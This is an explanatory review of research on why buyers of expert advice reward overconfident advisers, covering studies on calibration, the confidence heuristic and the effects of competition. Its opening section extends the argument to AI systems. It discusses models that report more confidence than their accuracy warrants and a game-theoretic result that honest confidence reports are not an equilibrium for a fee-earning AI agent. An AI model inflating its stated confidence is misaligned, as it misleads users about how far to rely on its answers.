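# How markets for expert advice reward overconfidence, and what this suggests about AI systems

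## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Overconfident advice expresses more certainty than its accuracy warrants. Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, cites work linking it to excessive trading by financial advisers' clients, costly lawsuits encouraged by lawyers' optimistic forecasts, and wars that leaders entered on the advice of overconfident intelligence officials.

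One common explanation is that markets reward overconfidence because of how buyers choose advisers. An adviser here is anyone whose judgments others buy, follow or watch, such as a television pundit, fund manager, stock analyst or professional forecaster. A buyer is anyone who chooses among advisers, whether a client, an employer, an audience or a software user. Buyers can hear how sure an adviser sounds, but they often cannot find out how often the adviser has been right. If they choose by confidence, confident advisers will prosper whether or not they are accurate. Some writers on AI risk treat this as a precedent. If users cannot tell how accurate AI systems are either, competition may favour systems that are confidently wrong.

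Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Buyers cannot easily see how accurate an adviser is.
2. They use the confidence the adviser shows as a stand-in for accuracy.
3. Confident advisers therefore win more custom than equally accurate advisers who hedge.
4. Competition strengthens the effect, because hedging costs more when a confident rival is standing by.
5. Companies sell AI systems under similar conditions, so AI systems should go the same way.

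Steps 1 to 4 are empirical claims about people, and each could hold in one market and fail in another. Step 1 is a matter of degree, though Van Zant points out that an adviser may wait months or years to learn whether a prediction came true, and so may the client. Psychologists call the habit in step 2 the confidence heuristic. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) directly supports steps 3 and 4 with an experiment in which people sold advice to one another. Overconfidence helped the sellers, and competition made them even more overconfident.

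Step 5 is an analogy. Evidence about pundits cannot establish it, because it depends on whether the conditions are alike and whether AI developers, or the training methods they use, respond to them as human advisers do. Some work on AI does not rely on the comparison. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user hands it a task, and they prove that honest reports of confidence are not an equilibrium of their two-period game. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, suggest that training on human ratings may teach a model to report more confidence if the raters like assurance, but they do not test this.

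### Accuracy, stated confidence and calibration

Accuracy is how often an adviser turns out to be right. A forecaster who calls 100 elections and gets 60 right has an accuracy, or hit rate, of 60%. Stated confidence is the certainty the adviser expresses, as a probability ("80% sure"), an interval ("growth between 2% and 3%") or just a choice of words. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. About 70% of the claims a well-calibrated adviser makes with 70% confidence come true.

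Michael and colleagues apply the same standard to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and measure overconfidence by subtracting accuracy from average stated confidence. They tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by nine percentage points. They tended to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, and these opposite errors partly cancel in the average.

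Good calibration also doesn't require much knowledge. Someone who answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question is perfectly calibrated if the correct answer is "yes" half the time, but is no help to anybody. Calibration adds to accuracy by letting the buyer know how much to stake on the advice.

### Three things called overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that psychologists have called "overconfidence". Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, like a student who believes she got five quiz questions right when she got three. Overplacement is wrongly thinking you did better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure that your belief is correct, whatever the belief is about. The usual test for overprecision asks people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range that they are 90%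 sure contains it. The ranges are too narrow, and in earlier studies that Moore and Healy cite, they contained the right answer less than half the time.

The three errors do not rise and fall together, so it matters which one is meant. Moore and Healy gave 82 people 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each, ranging from easy to hard. Before and after each quiz, participants put a probability on every possible score from 0 to 10, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant, under a payment rule that rewarded honest probabilities. After hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores by 0.79 of a point but placed themselves 1.36 points too low relative to the other participant. After easy quizzes they did the reverse, underestimating their own scores by 0.22 of a point and placing themselves 0.48 of a point too high.

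Overprecision showed no such reversal. When participants were about 90% confident that a range contained the true score, it did so 73% of the time, and confidence exceeded accuracy at every level of difficulty. To explain the reversals, Moore and Healy suppose that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so their guesses move towards what they expected beforehand. They concede that this theory does little to predict when overprecision should appear.

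For some decisions, overplacement is the error to worry about. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Kryptonite of Smart Decisions?*, summarising work on market entry, gives the example of someone opening a burger restaurant, who needs to cook better than the competition. Advisers may also overrate themselves against their competitors, but a client who has hired one still has to decide how much money to put behind a particular claim, and an overprecise adviser misleads the client about that. Van Zant focuses on overprecision for a similar reason: it is the form of overconfidence most directly tied to an adviser's job of helping others reach accurate judgments. From here on, overconfidence means overprecision.

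Moore and Healy point out that overprecision and overestimation are the same thing when an adviser picks one of two options and gives a probability that the pick is right. Being too sure of the pick means overestimating one's chance of having got it right. The example that follows is of this kind, but the choice of term doesn't affect it because the buyer loses the same amount either way.

### Two forecasters with the same picks

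Suppose two forecasters predict each week which of two stocks will do better. They always make the same pick, and they are right 60% of the time. The cautious forecaster claims to be 60% confident every week, and the bold forecaster claims to be 90% confident.

The Brier score is a standard way to grade such claims. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the pick was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. The expected scores are:

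- cautious: 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24
- bold: 0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.006 + 0.324 = 0.33

More generally, a forecaster with accuracy *a* who always states confidence *q* has an expected score of *a*(1 − *a*) + (*q* − *a*)². At 60% accuracy, the first term is 0.24 whatever confidence the forecaster states. The second term adds 0.09 for the bold forecaster, because of the gap between 90% and 60%. This penalty is large enough that the bold forecaster, who knows something about stocks, gets a worse score (0.33) than a person who knows nothing about them and says "50%" every week (0.25).

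The penalty vanishes only when *q* equals *a*, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule: a forecaster expects the best score by reporting the true belief. (Contests can undo this. Forecasters who must beat one another have reason to state extreme probabilities, according to a model by Lichtendahl and Winkler that LeCompte summarises for investors.)

A buyer who sees only the picks and the confidence has no reason to prefer the cautious forecaster, because the picks are identical. If the buyer takes the confidence at face value, the forecaster who says "90%" sounds like the better purchase.

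Checking the results helps less at first than a buyer might hope. After one week, the bold forecaster has the better Brier score 60% of the time, because the shared pick is right that often. He stays ahead as long as more than three-quarters of the picks have been right, and there is still about a one-in-six chance of that after ten weeks. A buyer who only counts correct picks will never tell the two forecasters apart, because they make the same picks. To find the difference, the buyer has to compare a long enough record of results with the confidence each forecaster stated at the time.

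### How the market becomes overconfident

If buyers do prefer the bold forecaster, there are three ways in which the advice they hear can become overconfident.

One of these ideas is market selection, in which advisers with a given trait gain customers, money or posts while others lose them. This can happen without anyone changing their mind or saying anything insincere. Suppose half of all forecasters say "60%" and half say "90%", and the bold half attract two-thirds of the clients. The average forecaster says 75%, but the average client hears 80%. If the cautious forecasters then start to go out of business, the gap between what clients hear and what is true widens.

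Another possibility is strategic inflation, where advisers privately hold a reasonable view but state more confidence than they have because they are rewarded for it. The remaining possibility is self-deception, where advisers come to believe their own claims. Van Zant describes a theory that this would help them, since people who sincerely think they are competent should be more convincing.

Van Zant tested whether people who overstate their confidence are knowingly inflating it or deceiving themselves. In one experiment, 362 online participants predicted whether stocks would end up above a given price. They first stated their confidence to a prospective client, who could pay for the prediction. Then they judged the same stocks in private, where a modified Brier score rewarded honesty. Some participants' messages to the client described their own skill ("a 70% chance that I can accurately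 tell you"), while others' described only the stock. The wording about skill raised the overconfidence that participants showed to clients, but had no detectable effect on the confidence they reported in private minutes later. If participants had convinced themselves, their private confidence should have risen too. In a further experiment, participants inflated their confidence only when they earned money for being hired.

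Working advisers report behaving similarly. Van Zant surveyed 94 people in jobs such as finance, law and consulting, using a scheme that rewards truthful answers. When asked about a time when convincing somebody of their expertise mattered for a client, a commission or their job, 37% said they had conveyed more confidence than they knew was justified. The figure was 16% for times when nothing like that was at stake.

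This is good evidence that strategic inflation happens, but weaker evidence that self-deception does not. A short experiment with a few stock predictions cannot show how ten years of being paid to sound certain affects a person's private beliefs. Van Zant also cites other studies in which the wish to look competent did produce sincere overconfidence. And participants were overconfident in private even when they had an incentive to be honest, before any strategic inflation was added. There are therefore plenty of sincerely overconfident people for selection to favor.

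By changing how advisers are paid, a buyer might bring out the better estimate that an adviser who inflates holds privately, but a self-deceived adviser has no better estimate to give. Inflation also does not prove that buyers currently reward it. In another of Van Zant's experiments, simulated clients penalised overconfidence on balance, yet over ten rounds the advisers still showed more overconfidence than people who made the same predictions privately, so some of what looks like a response to the market may be habit.

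### Rewarding confidence and rewarding error

The phrase "confidently wrong" combines confidence and inaccuracy, which a market can reward separately. A market rewards confidence if, among equally accurate advisers, the more confident ones do better. It rewards being wrong if, among equally confident advisers, the less accurate ones do better. The five-step argument depends only on the reward for confidence, and few studies show a reward for being wrong.

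Several experiments point the other way. Van Zant cites some in which buyers who received clear feedback on whether past advice was right favoured accurate advisers and punished overconfident ones. *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a second-hand account on the investing blog Crossing Wall Street of an experiment that Moore presented, reports that buyers in later rounds tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but that the appeal of confidence more than offset this. These buyers gave too little weight to past errors, but they did not reward them.

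Confidence does carry some information. Van Zant notes that it tends to go with accuracy and expertise, and in Moore and Healy's quizzes the people who gave the narrowest ranges also made the closest estimates. A buyer who follows confidence will therefore get some accuracy too, and is misled only to the extent that confidence exceeds accuracy. Applied to AI, the argument implies that systems will claim more certainty than their accuracy supports. It does not imply that competition will make them less accurate, and a developer whose users like confident answers could also please them by making the answers better.

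## How buyers judge advisers whose accuracy they cannot see

Psychologists largely agree that buyers who cannot check advisers' accuracy tend to trust the ones who sound surer, but they disagree about why. The reason matters to the market argument because it affects how buyers will respond when they do get evidence about accuracy. If they trust confidence out of habit and keep doing so despite the evidence, overconfident advisers can stay in business indefinitely. If they only assume provisionally that confident advisers are accurate, that assumption protects overconfident advisers until somebody checks their record.

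### Two accounts of why confidence persuades

Price and Stone (2004, *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*) asked college students to assess two fictional financial advisers who estimated the probability that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments.

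Price and Stone had students judge two advisers who always agreed on whether a stock would rise or fall, and who were both right on 18 of 24 trials. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) explains that the overconfident adviser went 15 percentage points further in the same direction, turning a 65% chance of a rise into 80%. Although the students saw how the stocks did, the advisers' confidence influenced the students' judgments of how much each adviser knew and, in the third experiment, of how many correct calls each had made. Price and Stone concluded that people use a confidence heuristic, assuming that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

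The students may have been less careless than this suggests. Whenever a stock went the way both advisers expected, the overconfident adviser's number was closer to the outcome. Anyone keeping score trial by trial would have seen him win 18 to 6, as the bold forecaster in the earlier example beats the cautious one in most weeks. Price and Stone acknowledged that students might have liked the extreme judgments for making clearer distinctions.

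The rival account comes from research on witnesses. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), students judged a confident and an unconfident witness to a car accident. According to a summary in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the students at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, the students found the unconfident one more credible.

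MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, followed this up by asking participants to choose between two witnesses who contradicted each other. Whom participants believed depended on whether a witness's confidence had been justified, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their choice. They infer a "presumption of calibration", meaning that people treat confidence as a valid guide to accuracy until they get evidence about how well the two match in a particular person.

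In these studies, "calibration" means something looser than a match between stated confidence and hit rate. Tenney and her co-authors describe it as "being confident when right and unconfident when wrong", which a witness can do without giving any numbers. Even this looser calibration takes some sophistication to notice. In four experiments reported in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children aged five and six judged informants by their confidence and by their accuracy, but only adults considered whether the two matched.

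When buyers get no feedback on accuracy, the confidence heuristic and the presumption of calibration both predict that more confident advisers will have more influence. When buyers do get feedback, the confidence heuristic predicts that they will still use confidence as a shortcut. The presumption of calibration predicts that they will use the adviser's results, and that an adviser who was confidently wrong will end up with less credibility than one who was hesitantly wrong. Publishing advisers' records may therefore do little to help accurate advisers if the confidence heuristic is right, but could help them a lot if the presumption of calibration is.

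### Why a sensible buyer might trust confidence

Confidence is often a good guide to knowledge. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two friends choosing between restaurants. Ava's sister has eaten at both and much preferred the Thai one, while Ben has heard nothing about either. Ava will probably sound surer than Ben, and he would do well to go along with her even if she never explains why. Pulford and colleagues credit this idea to Thomas and McFadyen, who proved that deferring to the more confident person leads to the best joint choice when both people want the same outcome and express confidence in proportion to the strength of their evidence.

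To test this, Pulford and colleagues asked pairs of students to pick out a suspect from nine photographs. Each student worked from a different computer-made likeness, one good and one poor, and could talk to the partner but not see the partner's likeness. In a pilot study, people with a good likeness picked the right face 73% of the time, and their confidence when they did averaged 71%. People with a poor likeness picked it only 7% of the time, and their confidence in the wrong faces they chose averaged 38%. A student with a poor likeness therefore had good reason to defer to a partner who sounded much surer. The experiments confirmed that better evidence made people more confident and that their confidence made them persuasive. Confidence was about as persuasive by instant message as face to face, which suggests that people conveyed it mostly through words.

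Unlike friends choosing a restaurant, an adviser and a client may not have the same interests. Pulford and colleagues note that a customer has little reason to be impressed when a used-car dealer says confidently that a car will last another five years. Many professional advisers are in the dealer's position to some extent because, as Sah and colleagues point out, they earn money when people buy or follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate.

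An honest person's confidence can also become misleading. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how this happened to eyewitnesses before people understood the dangers of misidentification. A police officer might show a witness a line-up of only suspects and, after the witness hesitantly picked one, say that the choice was clearly right. By the trial, the witness sincerely felt sure, and the jury saw only this later confidence.

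Confidence might still be informative when interests diverge, provided that speakers are penalized for being confidently wrong. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) argue in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* that a confident statement commits the speaker to it. The speaker loses reputation if the statement proves unreliable, which gives listeners a reason to believe it. *Why evolution made us overconfident*, a University of Bath summary of research done there, presents a related theory in which overconfidence, meaning the belief that you are better than you are, resembles a peacock's tail, a burden that reveals hidden ability because only the able can carry it.

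Vullioud and colleagues found the penalty for misplaced confidence that their theory requires. Participants who received the same advice from a confident and an unconfident person were more likely to follow the confident one. When the advice turned out to be bad, they came to trust the unconfident person more. Other experiments compared people whom participants had followed for their confidence with people followed for their competence. After equally bad advice, those followed for their confidence lost more trust. This comparison separates the penalty for misplaced confidence from ordinary disappointment with bad advice.

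Both theories depend on advisers being penalized when they sound certain and turn out to be wrong. If clients never find out that the advice was wrong, they can't penalize the adviser, so any adviser can sound certain without risk.

### Guessing weights with and without feedback

Sah and colleagues tested the two accounts by changing what people could find out about an adviser. In their first study, 184 participants, over 90% of them students, estimated the weights of ten people from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Participants knew that every weight was between 90 and 230 pounds, and they divided their confidence among 14 ten-pound bands. After each estimate they received advice, for example that the adviser was 65% confident the person weighed between 90 and 99 pounds, and they could then revise the estimate. They earned up to two tickets per photograph in a lottery for $100 prizes,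 under a scoring rule that rewarded honest probabilities.

The advisers were fictional. Participants heard that their adviser had seen a full-body picture of each person, so they had a good reason to listen. Each participant got one adviser, who was either confident (95% sure on average) or unconfident (30% sure), and either accurate or inaccurate. On the first five photographs, the accurate advisers always named the right band and the inaccurate ones always missed it, by two to four bands. Participants learned the true weight each time. On the last five photographs, all advisers gave correct advice without stating their confidence, and participants got no feedback. They then rated the adviser on qualities such as competence and reliability, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a credibility score.

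Confident advisers who had been wrong got the lowest average score, 2.23, against 2.84 for unconfident advisers who had been wrong. Among accurate advisers the order was reversed, with 4.00 for the confident and 3.67 for the unconfident. Confidence therefore helped advisers who were right and hurt those who were wrong, as the presumption of calibration predicts. (Strictly speaking, the unconfident adviser who was always wrong was overconfident too, having claimed 30% and achieved nothing. But the gap was 30 points rather than 95.)

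Sah and colleagues also measured how far participants moved towards the advice. Someone who guesses 150 pounds, is advised 170 and settles on 165 has moved three-quarters of the way, or 0.75. Accuracy had a large effect on this measure, and confidence had no significant effect.

The second study had 377 participants, again mostly students, and used five photographs. One group got free feedback on the adviser's accuracy after each photograph, another got none, and a third could buy the feedback for one lottery ticket per photograph. The table shows how far, on average, participants in both studies moved towards the advice.

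| Accuracy feedback | Confident advisers | Unconfident advisers | Accurate advisers | Inaccurate advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, first study | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Free, second study | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| One lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

When feedback was free, the second study produced largely the same results as the first. Participants followed accurate advisers and gave confident advisers who were wrong the lowest credibility score (2.39, against 2.98 for unconfident advisers who were wrong). Unlike in the first study, they did not mark down accurate advisers for lacking confidence. Once they could see who was right, they cared mainly about accuracy and penalised poor calibration only in overconfident advisers.

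Without feedback, participants could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones and followed the confident ones. They gave an adviser who was both confident and accurate a credibility score of 4.41 when they could see the accuracy, but only 3.54 when they could not. Yet even without feedback they followed this adviser's advice almost completely, moving their estimates by 0.89, about as far as the 0.84 with feedback. Surveys that ask clients how much they trust their advisers could therefore understate how much an adviser's confidence influences them.

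### Confidence discourages checking

When feedback cost a lottery ticket, only 44% of participants ever bought any. They were less likely to buy it when the adviser sounded confident. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. On average, participants checked a confident adviser on about one photograph in eight and an unconfident adviser on nearly one in three.

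People who bought no feedback moved 0.83 of the way towards a confident adviser and 0.42 of the way towards an unconfident one. Among those who bought it, confidence made no difference (0.67 and 0.68). Participants chose whether to buy, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the comparison cannot prove that buying feedback stopped them relying on confidence. But the result is consistent with what happened when feedback was free.

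This is a problem for the more optimistic of the two accounts. On that account, buyers presume that an adviser is well calibrated only until they see evidence to the contrary, but the presumption makes them less likely to look for that evidence. An overconfident adviser would therefore benefit from less scrutiny as well as from being more persuasive, and buyers would do the least checking where it is most needed.

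The participants who saved their tickets may have had good reason to. A ticket was half the most they could earn on a photograph, and the feedback came after their final estimate, so it could only help with later estimates. If you believe an adviser who claims to be 95% sure, you expect to learn almost nothing by checking, but much more if the adviser claims to be only 30% sure. An overconfident adviser can therefore go undetected even when each buyer acts reasonably in not checking.

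Free feedback may also help less in practice than it did in these experiments. Price and Stone's students had feedback and still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest several reasons for the different result. The students did not make their own forecasts and do not appear to have had money at stake. Their two advisers had identical records and differed in confidence by 15 percentage points rather than 65.

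On the last two points, Price and Stone's advisers look more like real advisers than Sah and colleagues' do. Few professionals are right or wrong five times in a row while claiming near certainty, and rival advisers may have very similar records. Sah and colleagues made overconfidence about as easy to spot as possible. Their results show that buyers punish overconfidence once they spot it, but not that buyers would notice it in a fund manager who is right 60% of the time and claims to be 75% sure.

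### Hedging that buyers accept

The argument that markets reward overconfidence assumes that advisers lose customers by hedging, but this seems to depend on how they hedge. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people forecast an uncertain event after receiving advice. Like earlier researchers, they found that people thought better of confident advisers than of advisers who said they were "not sure". But people did not think less of advisers for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for saying that one result was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, people were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice.

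Chicago Booth's research summary *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports an exception: participants disliked it when an adviser who otherwise appeared confident added "probably".

In these results, buyers appear to penalise advisers much more for sounding unsure of their own judgment than for saying that the outcome is uncertain. An adviser who says "I'm not sure, but I think the home team will win" sounds unsure of her judgment, while one who says "the home team has a 60% chance of winning" may be quite sure that the game is close. A well-calibrated adviser might therefore keep clients by stating the odds firmly.

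Five years later, the same researchers tested whether people would act on such advice. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who earned bonuses for accurate predictions. Most of the studies were about sports. In one, participants predicted the total points in a football game and then saw a statistical model's prediction. Some read only that its best guess was 45 points. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the model's.

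In 11 of the 12 studies, participants were more likely to follow the advice when it came with an interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Neither the quality of the advice nor information about the adviser's past performance changed this. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that an interval lets people test their own guess. Someone who predicted 70 points can see that this is unlikely according to the model, and may be more inclined to defer to it.

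This is strong evidence that advisers do not lose influence by adding an honest interval to their best guess. But the studies compared this with giving a best guess alone, which is not a claim of certainty. No participant saw a falsely precise interval, such as a 75% chance of between 43 and 47 points. (One study did compare a wider interval with a narrower one, but these were 95% and 75% intervals, respectively, so neither was overconfident.) Overconfident advisers compete by offering this kind of false precision, and buyers in Radzevick and Moore's market did favor more precise estimates. A cautious adviser therefore has less to fear from a rival who gives only a number than from one who gives an interval that is too narrow.

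Some buyers may distrust high confidence in itself. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation seems highly certain. It also finds that advisers can appear more expert by lowering their average confidence while varying it more from one prediction to the next. Favoring advisers whose confidence varies would be sound, because one who is 95% sure of everything doesn't help buyers tell which predictions to rely on.

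In Price and Stone's third experiment, students with a greater "need for cognition", a measure of how much people engage in and enjoy thinking, had a stronger preference for the overconfident adviser. This makes it harder to conclude that thoughtful clients will curb overconfidence in the market. Reflectiveness and enjoyment of thinking are different traits, so both findings can be true, but they leave it unclear which clients would turn away an overconfident adviser.

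### Overconfidence that goes unpunished

In the witness and weight-guessing experiments, people punished misplaced confidence when they saw it, but *When overconfidence is revealed to others* (Kennedy, Anderson and Moore, 2013) found that they sometimes do not. According to a summary of its three studies in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), people who acted confidently in groups gained status while the other members did not know their ability. Even after the other members received clear, objective information about everyone's performance, they did not give the overconfident members lower status than those who had judged themselves accurately.

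Tenney and colleagues suspected that the difference lay in how people had expressed their confidence. The witnesses had put it into words, while the people in Kennedy, Anderson and Moore's studies had shown it mainly through tone of voice and posture. To test this, Tenney and colleagues had 444 online participants choose one of two men as a partner for a task of reading emotions in faces. The pair's average score would determine the participant's chance of winning $50. Both men had already done a practice round.

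Some participants read statements by the two men about the practice round. One man was confident he had done better than the vast majority, and the other thought he had probably scored below average. Other participants watched videos in which the men talked about where they came from and did not mention the task. One man spread his arms over the neighboring chairs and spoke confidently, while the other leaned forward, looked down and spoke timidly.

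At first, 68% of those who read the statements and 69% of those who watched the videos chose the confident man. After participants learned that both men had scored below average, support for him fell to 40% among readers but only to 67% among viewers. Similarly, in a replication with 201 people and a different task, 36% of readers and 66% of viewers chose the confident man after learning of the disappointing scores. A version with female actors showed the same pattern.

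Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability. A bad score can disprove someone's claim to have beaten most people, but it does not contradict a loud voice, because speaking loudly is not a specific claim. Consistent with this, confident body language did count against people in a further experiment that clearly tied it to a claim that could be proved wrong.

The comparison is imperfect. The man in the video never said how well he had done, and he may not have been overconfident about it. The cautious man in the written version correctly predicted his own poor score, so participants may have been rewarding him for judging himself accurately as well as punishing his rival. The confident statement was also a boast about beating other people, which is overplacement rather than overprecision.

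The findings suggest that an adviser could get the benefits of confidence without the risk by having a confident manner and avoiding specific predictions. Sah and colleagues note that the predictions of political candidates and management consultants are often hard to assess because they are vague, come with many conditions and take too long to come true. To hold such an adviser to account, a client first has to get him to make a definite claim and say how sure he is of it.

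### Students, small prizes and scripted advisers

Much of this evidence comes from college students, including the participants in Price and Stone's experiments and in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, and nearly all of those who guessed weights. The basic attraction of confidence does not seem limited to students, since Tenney and colleagues found it among online workers, who are typically older and have more work experience. Gaertig and Simmons also recruited participants online for their sports studies. Sah and colleagues caution that the effects may vary between cultures with different norms about expressing confidence.

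The finding that confidence discourages checking rests on less evidence, as it comes from the 126 people in the second weight-guessing study who could buy feedback. If confidence had no effect, a difference as large as that between 35% and 53% would arise by chance about 4% of the time. For the difference in how often people bought feedback, the figure is about 0.1%. These results are good reason to take the effect seriously, but not to assume that it is equally large among people choosing a pension fund.

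Small stakes could bias the results in either direction. Someone investing a life's savings has more reason to check an adviser than someone playing for a share in a $100 prize. But checking is much harder outside the laboratory, where results come slowly and may depend heavily on luck. Real clients can ask for references or get a second opinion, which participants guessing weights could not do. Clients may also know how the adviser is paid. Sah and colleagues did not vary the advisers' incentives, and they expect that knowing an adviser earned more for being accurate would change how much people trusted that adviser.

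Each participant in the weight-guessing task also had just one adviser, whose confidence followed a script. Real advisers have rivals and can change how confident they sound when they see what clients prefer.

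## How competition raises the confidence advisers state

An adviser who sells advice has a reason to sound sure even without rivals, because the customer can choose not to buy any. A rival adds a second reason, since the adviser now has to sound surer than someone else. The market argument claims that competition itself makes overconfidence worse, so the difference matters. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore separated the two reasons by running one experiment in which advisers competed and another in which each adviser was a customer's only adviser.

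### Selling with and without rivals

According to the account on Crossing Wall Street, buyers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs, and in each of eight rounds they bought advice from one of four other volunteers who competed to sell it. Before choosing, buyers could see how confident each adviser was but not which weights the adviser had picked, so advisers could attract buyers only with confidence or a good record.

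The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and their mistakes did not cancel out the advantage. The advisers' answers became more precise as the game went on.

The escalation disappeared when buyers only had to decide whether to buy from a single adviser. Radzevick and Moore found that advisers with one customer each were still overconfident, and that this helped them sell, but competition made advisers even more overconfident.

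One likely reason is that rivalry raises how sure an adviser needs to sound. If a lone adviser can win a client by claiming 75% confidence, claiming 85% gains nothing. With three rivals, 75% is no longer enough once one of them claims 80%, and another then has to claim 85% to compete. Only the risk of making a confident mistake holds the advisers back.

In another experiment, Radzevick and Moore varied the quality of the advisers, and competition still drove overconfidence. They ran it to test whether the earlier result arose only because equally good advisers have little except confidence to compete on. They blame the buyers, writing in a passage Van Zant quotes that customers who reward confidence without adequately penalizing errors are "getting what they paid for".

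These experiments show how competition affects people who are already selling advice, but they don't show how much selling itself adds to the overconfidence people already have. Gaertig and Simmons point out that there is no reason to think advisers are immune to the general tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. To measure the effect of selling, researchers have to compare advisers with people who make the same judgments but have nobody to impress.

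### What selling adds to private overconfidence

To make this comparison, Van Zant had 216 online participants make ten of the stock predictions described earlier. Some made them in private. The others tried to sell each prediction to a client who first saw only how confident they were, and each sale earned them a ticket in a raffle for $50. After every stock, advisers learned whether they had been right and whether the client had bought.

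The client was really an algorithm that Van Zant designed to imitate the choices of 101 earlier participants while ensuring that overconfidence gave no net advantage. In the opening round, each extra percentage point of confidence raised the odds of a sale by 5%. In later rounds, confidence made no difference if the adviser's last prediction had been right, but each point lowered the odds of the next sale by 5% if that prediction had been wrong.

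Advisers were still more overconfident than private participants in the tenth and last round, and they lost sales because of it. An adviser with a typical record who stated about 14 points less confidence than average would have been 11% more likely to make the next sale.

The effect of selling was small, though. Participants overall averaged 81% confidence and 53% accuracy. The advisers averaged 82% confidence, which implies an average of about 79% for the private participants. Selling therefore added about three percentage points to an existing overconfidence of about 25 points.

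The advisers may have failed to adjust because the client's reactions included a good deal of random variation, which made them hard to read. Van Zant accepts that a plainer warning might have helped. Still, the extra overconfidence persisted among advisers who had seen a fairly strong link between confident errors and lost sales (a correlation of 0.4 or more). Only 16 advisers saw a correlation above 0.5, too few to show whether a harsher client would have changed their behavior. Private participants lowered their confidence after a wrong prediction and advisers did not, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

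Van Zant's participants exaggerated their confidence only when they earned money for getting hired. Those who had nothing to gain stated slightly less confidence to the client than they did in private, though the difference was not statistically significant. Van Zant attributes the exaggeration to a habit of projecting confidence in order to look competent. The results count against another explanation, that advisers exaggerate to be helpful because listeners find a definite judgment more informative. Advisers with that motive would exaggerate with or without a reward.

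People also inflate their confidence when they have no advice to sell. Van Zant asked 360 participants for ranges they were 90% sure contained the weight of a person in a photograph. The ranges contained the true weight only 61% of the time. Some participants could earn up to $10 if a stranger who saw their ranges thought they were experts. They gave narrower ranges for the stranger to see than they gave in private, while participants without this incentive did not. Employees hoping for promotion have a similar incentive to seem expert.

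Van Zant recommends that buyers choose advisers who earn a salary, or bonuses for client satisfaction, over those who earn money by winning clients. If that is impossible, buyers can ask how likely an event is rather than how confident the adviser is in the prediction, so that the question seems less like a test of competence.

### Do advisers believe their own claims?

Van Zant concluded that advisers knowingly exaggerate rather than deceive themselves. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) concluded otherwise in *Deception and Self-Deception*, because people in their experiments who expected to persuade others also became more confident in private.

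Researchers gave 288 people in Munich an intelligence test and compared each person's score with those of three others. Half of the participants then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers", face to face, that they had scored in the top two of their group of four. Before any interviews, all participants privately stated the probability that they were in the top two, under a payment scheme that rewarded honesty.

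Since two people in every four come in the top two, well-calibrated answers would average 50%. Participants who knew nothing about the interviews averaged 57.8%, and those who expected to persuade an employer averaged 62.0%. This difference was barely significant, and it is not significant if one participant who answered 5% is left out. But when Schwardmann and van der Weele repeated the experiment with 400 people, the difference was larger, with averages of 54.4% and 60.8%.

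They also tested whether private confidence helps people persuade others. Before the interviews, a computer gave each candidate a hint about the result, which had a one-in-four chance of being wrong, so some candidates became more or less confident by luck. Each candidate then told the employer, in one sentence, the probability that they were in the top two. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the employer's estimate by about 0.3 points. Private confidence still had an effect after accounting for the probability the candidate stated, so employers were probably also responding to something like voice or expression.

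Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) identify one way people might come to believe their own claims. Their participants, too, were more likely to overestimate their performance when they expected to persuade others. When they could gather information about how they had done, they searched in a way that made good news more likely, and the confidence they gained made them more persuasive. Imperfect Cognitions' *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), a blog post about related experiments, describes another possibility, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that people reason to find arguments that will persuade others, and end up persuading themselves.

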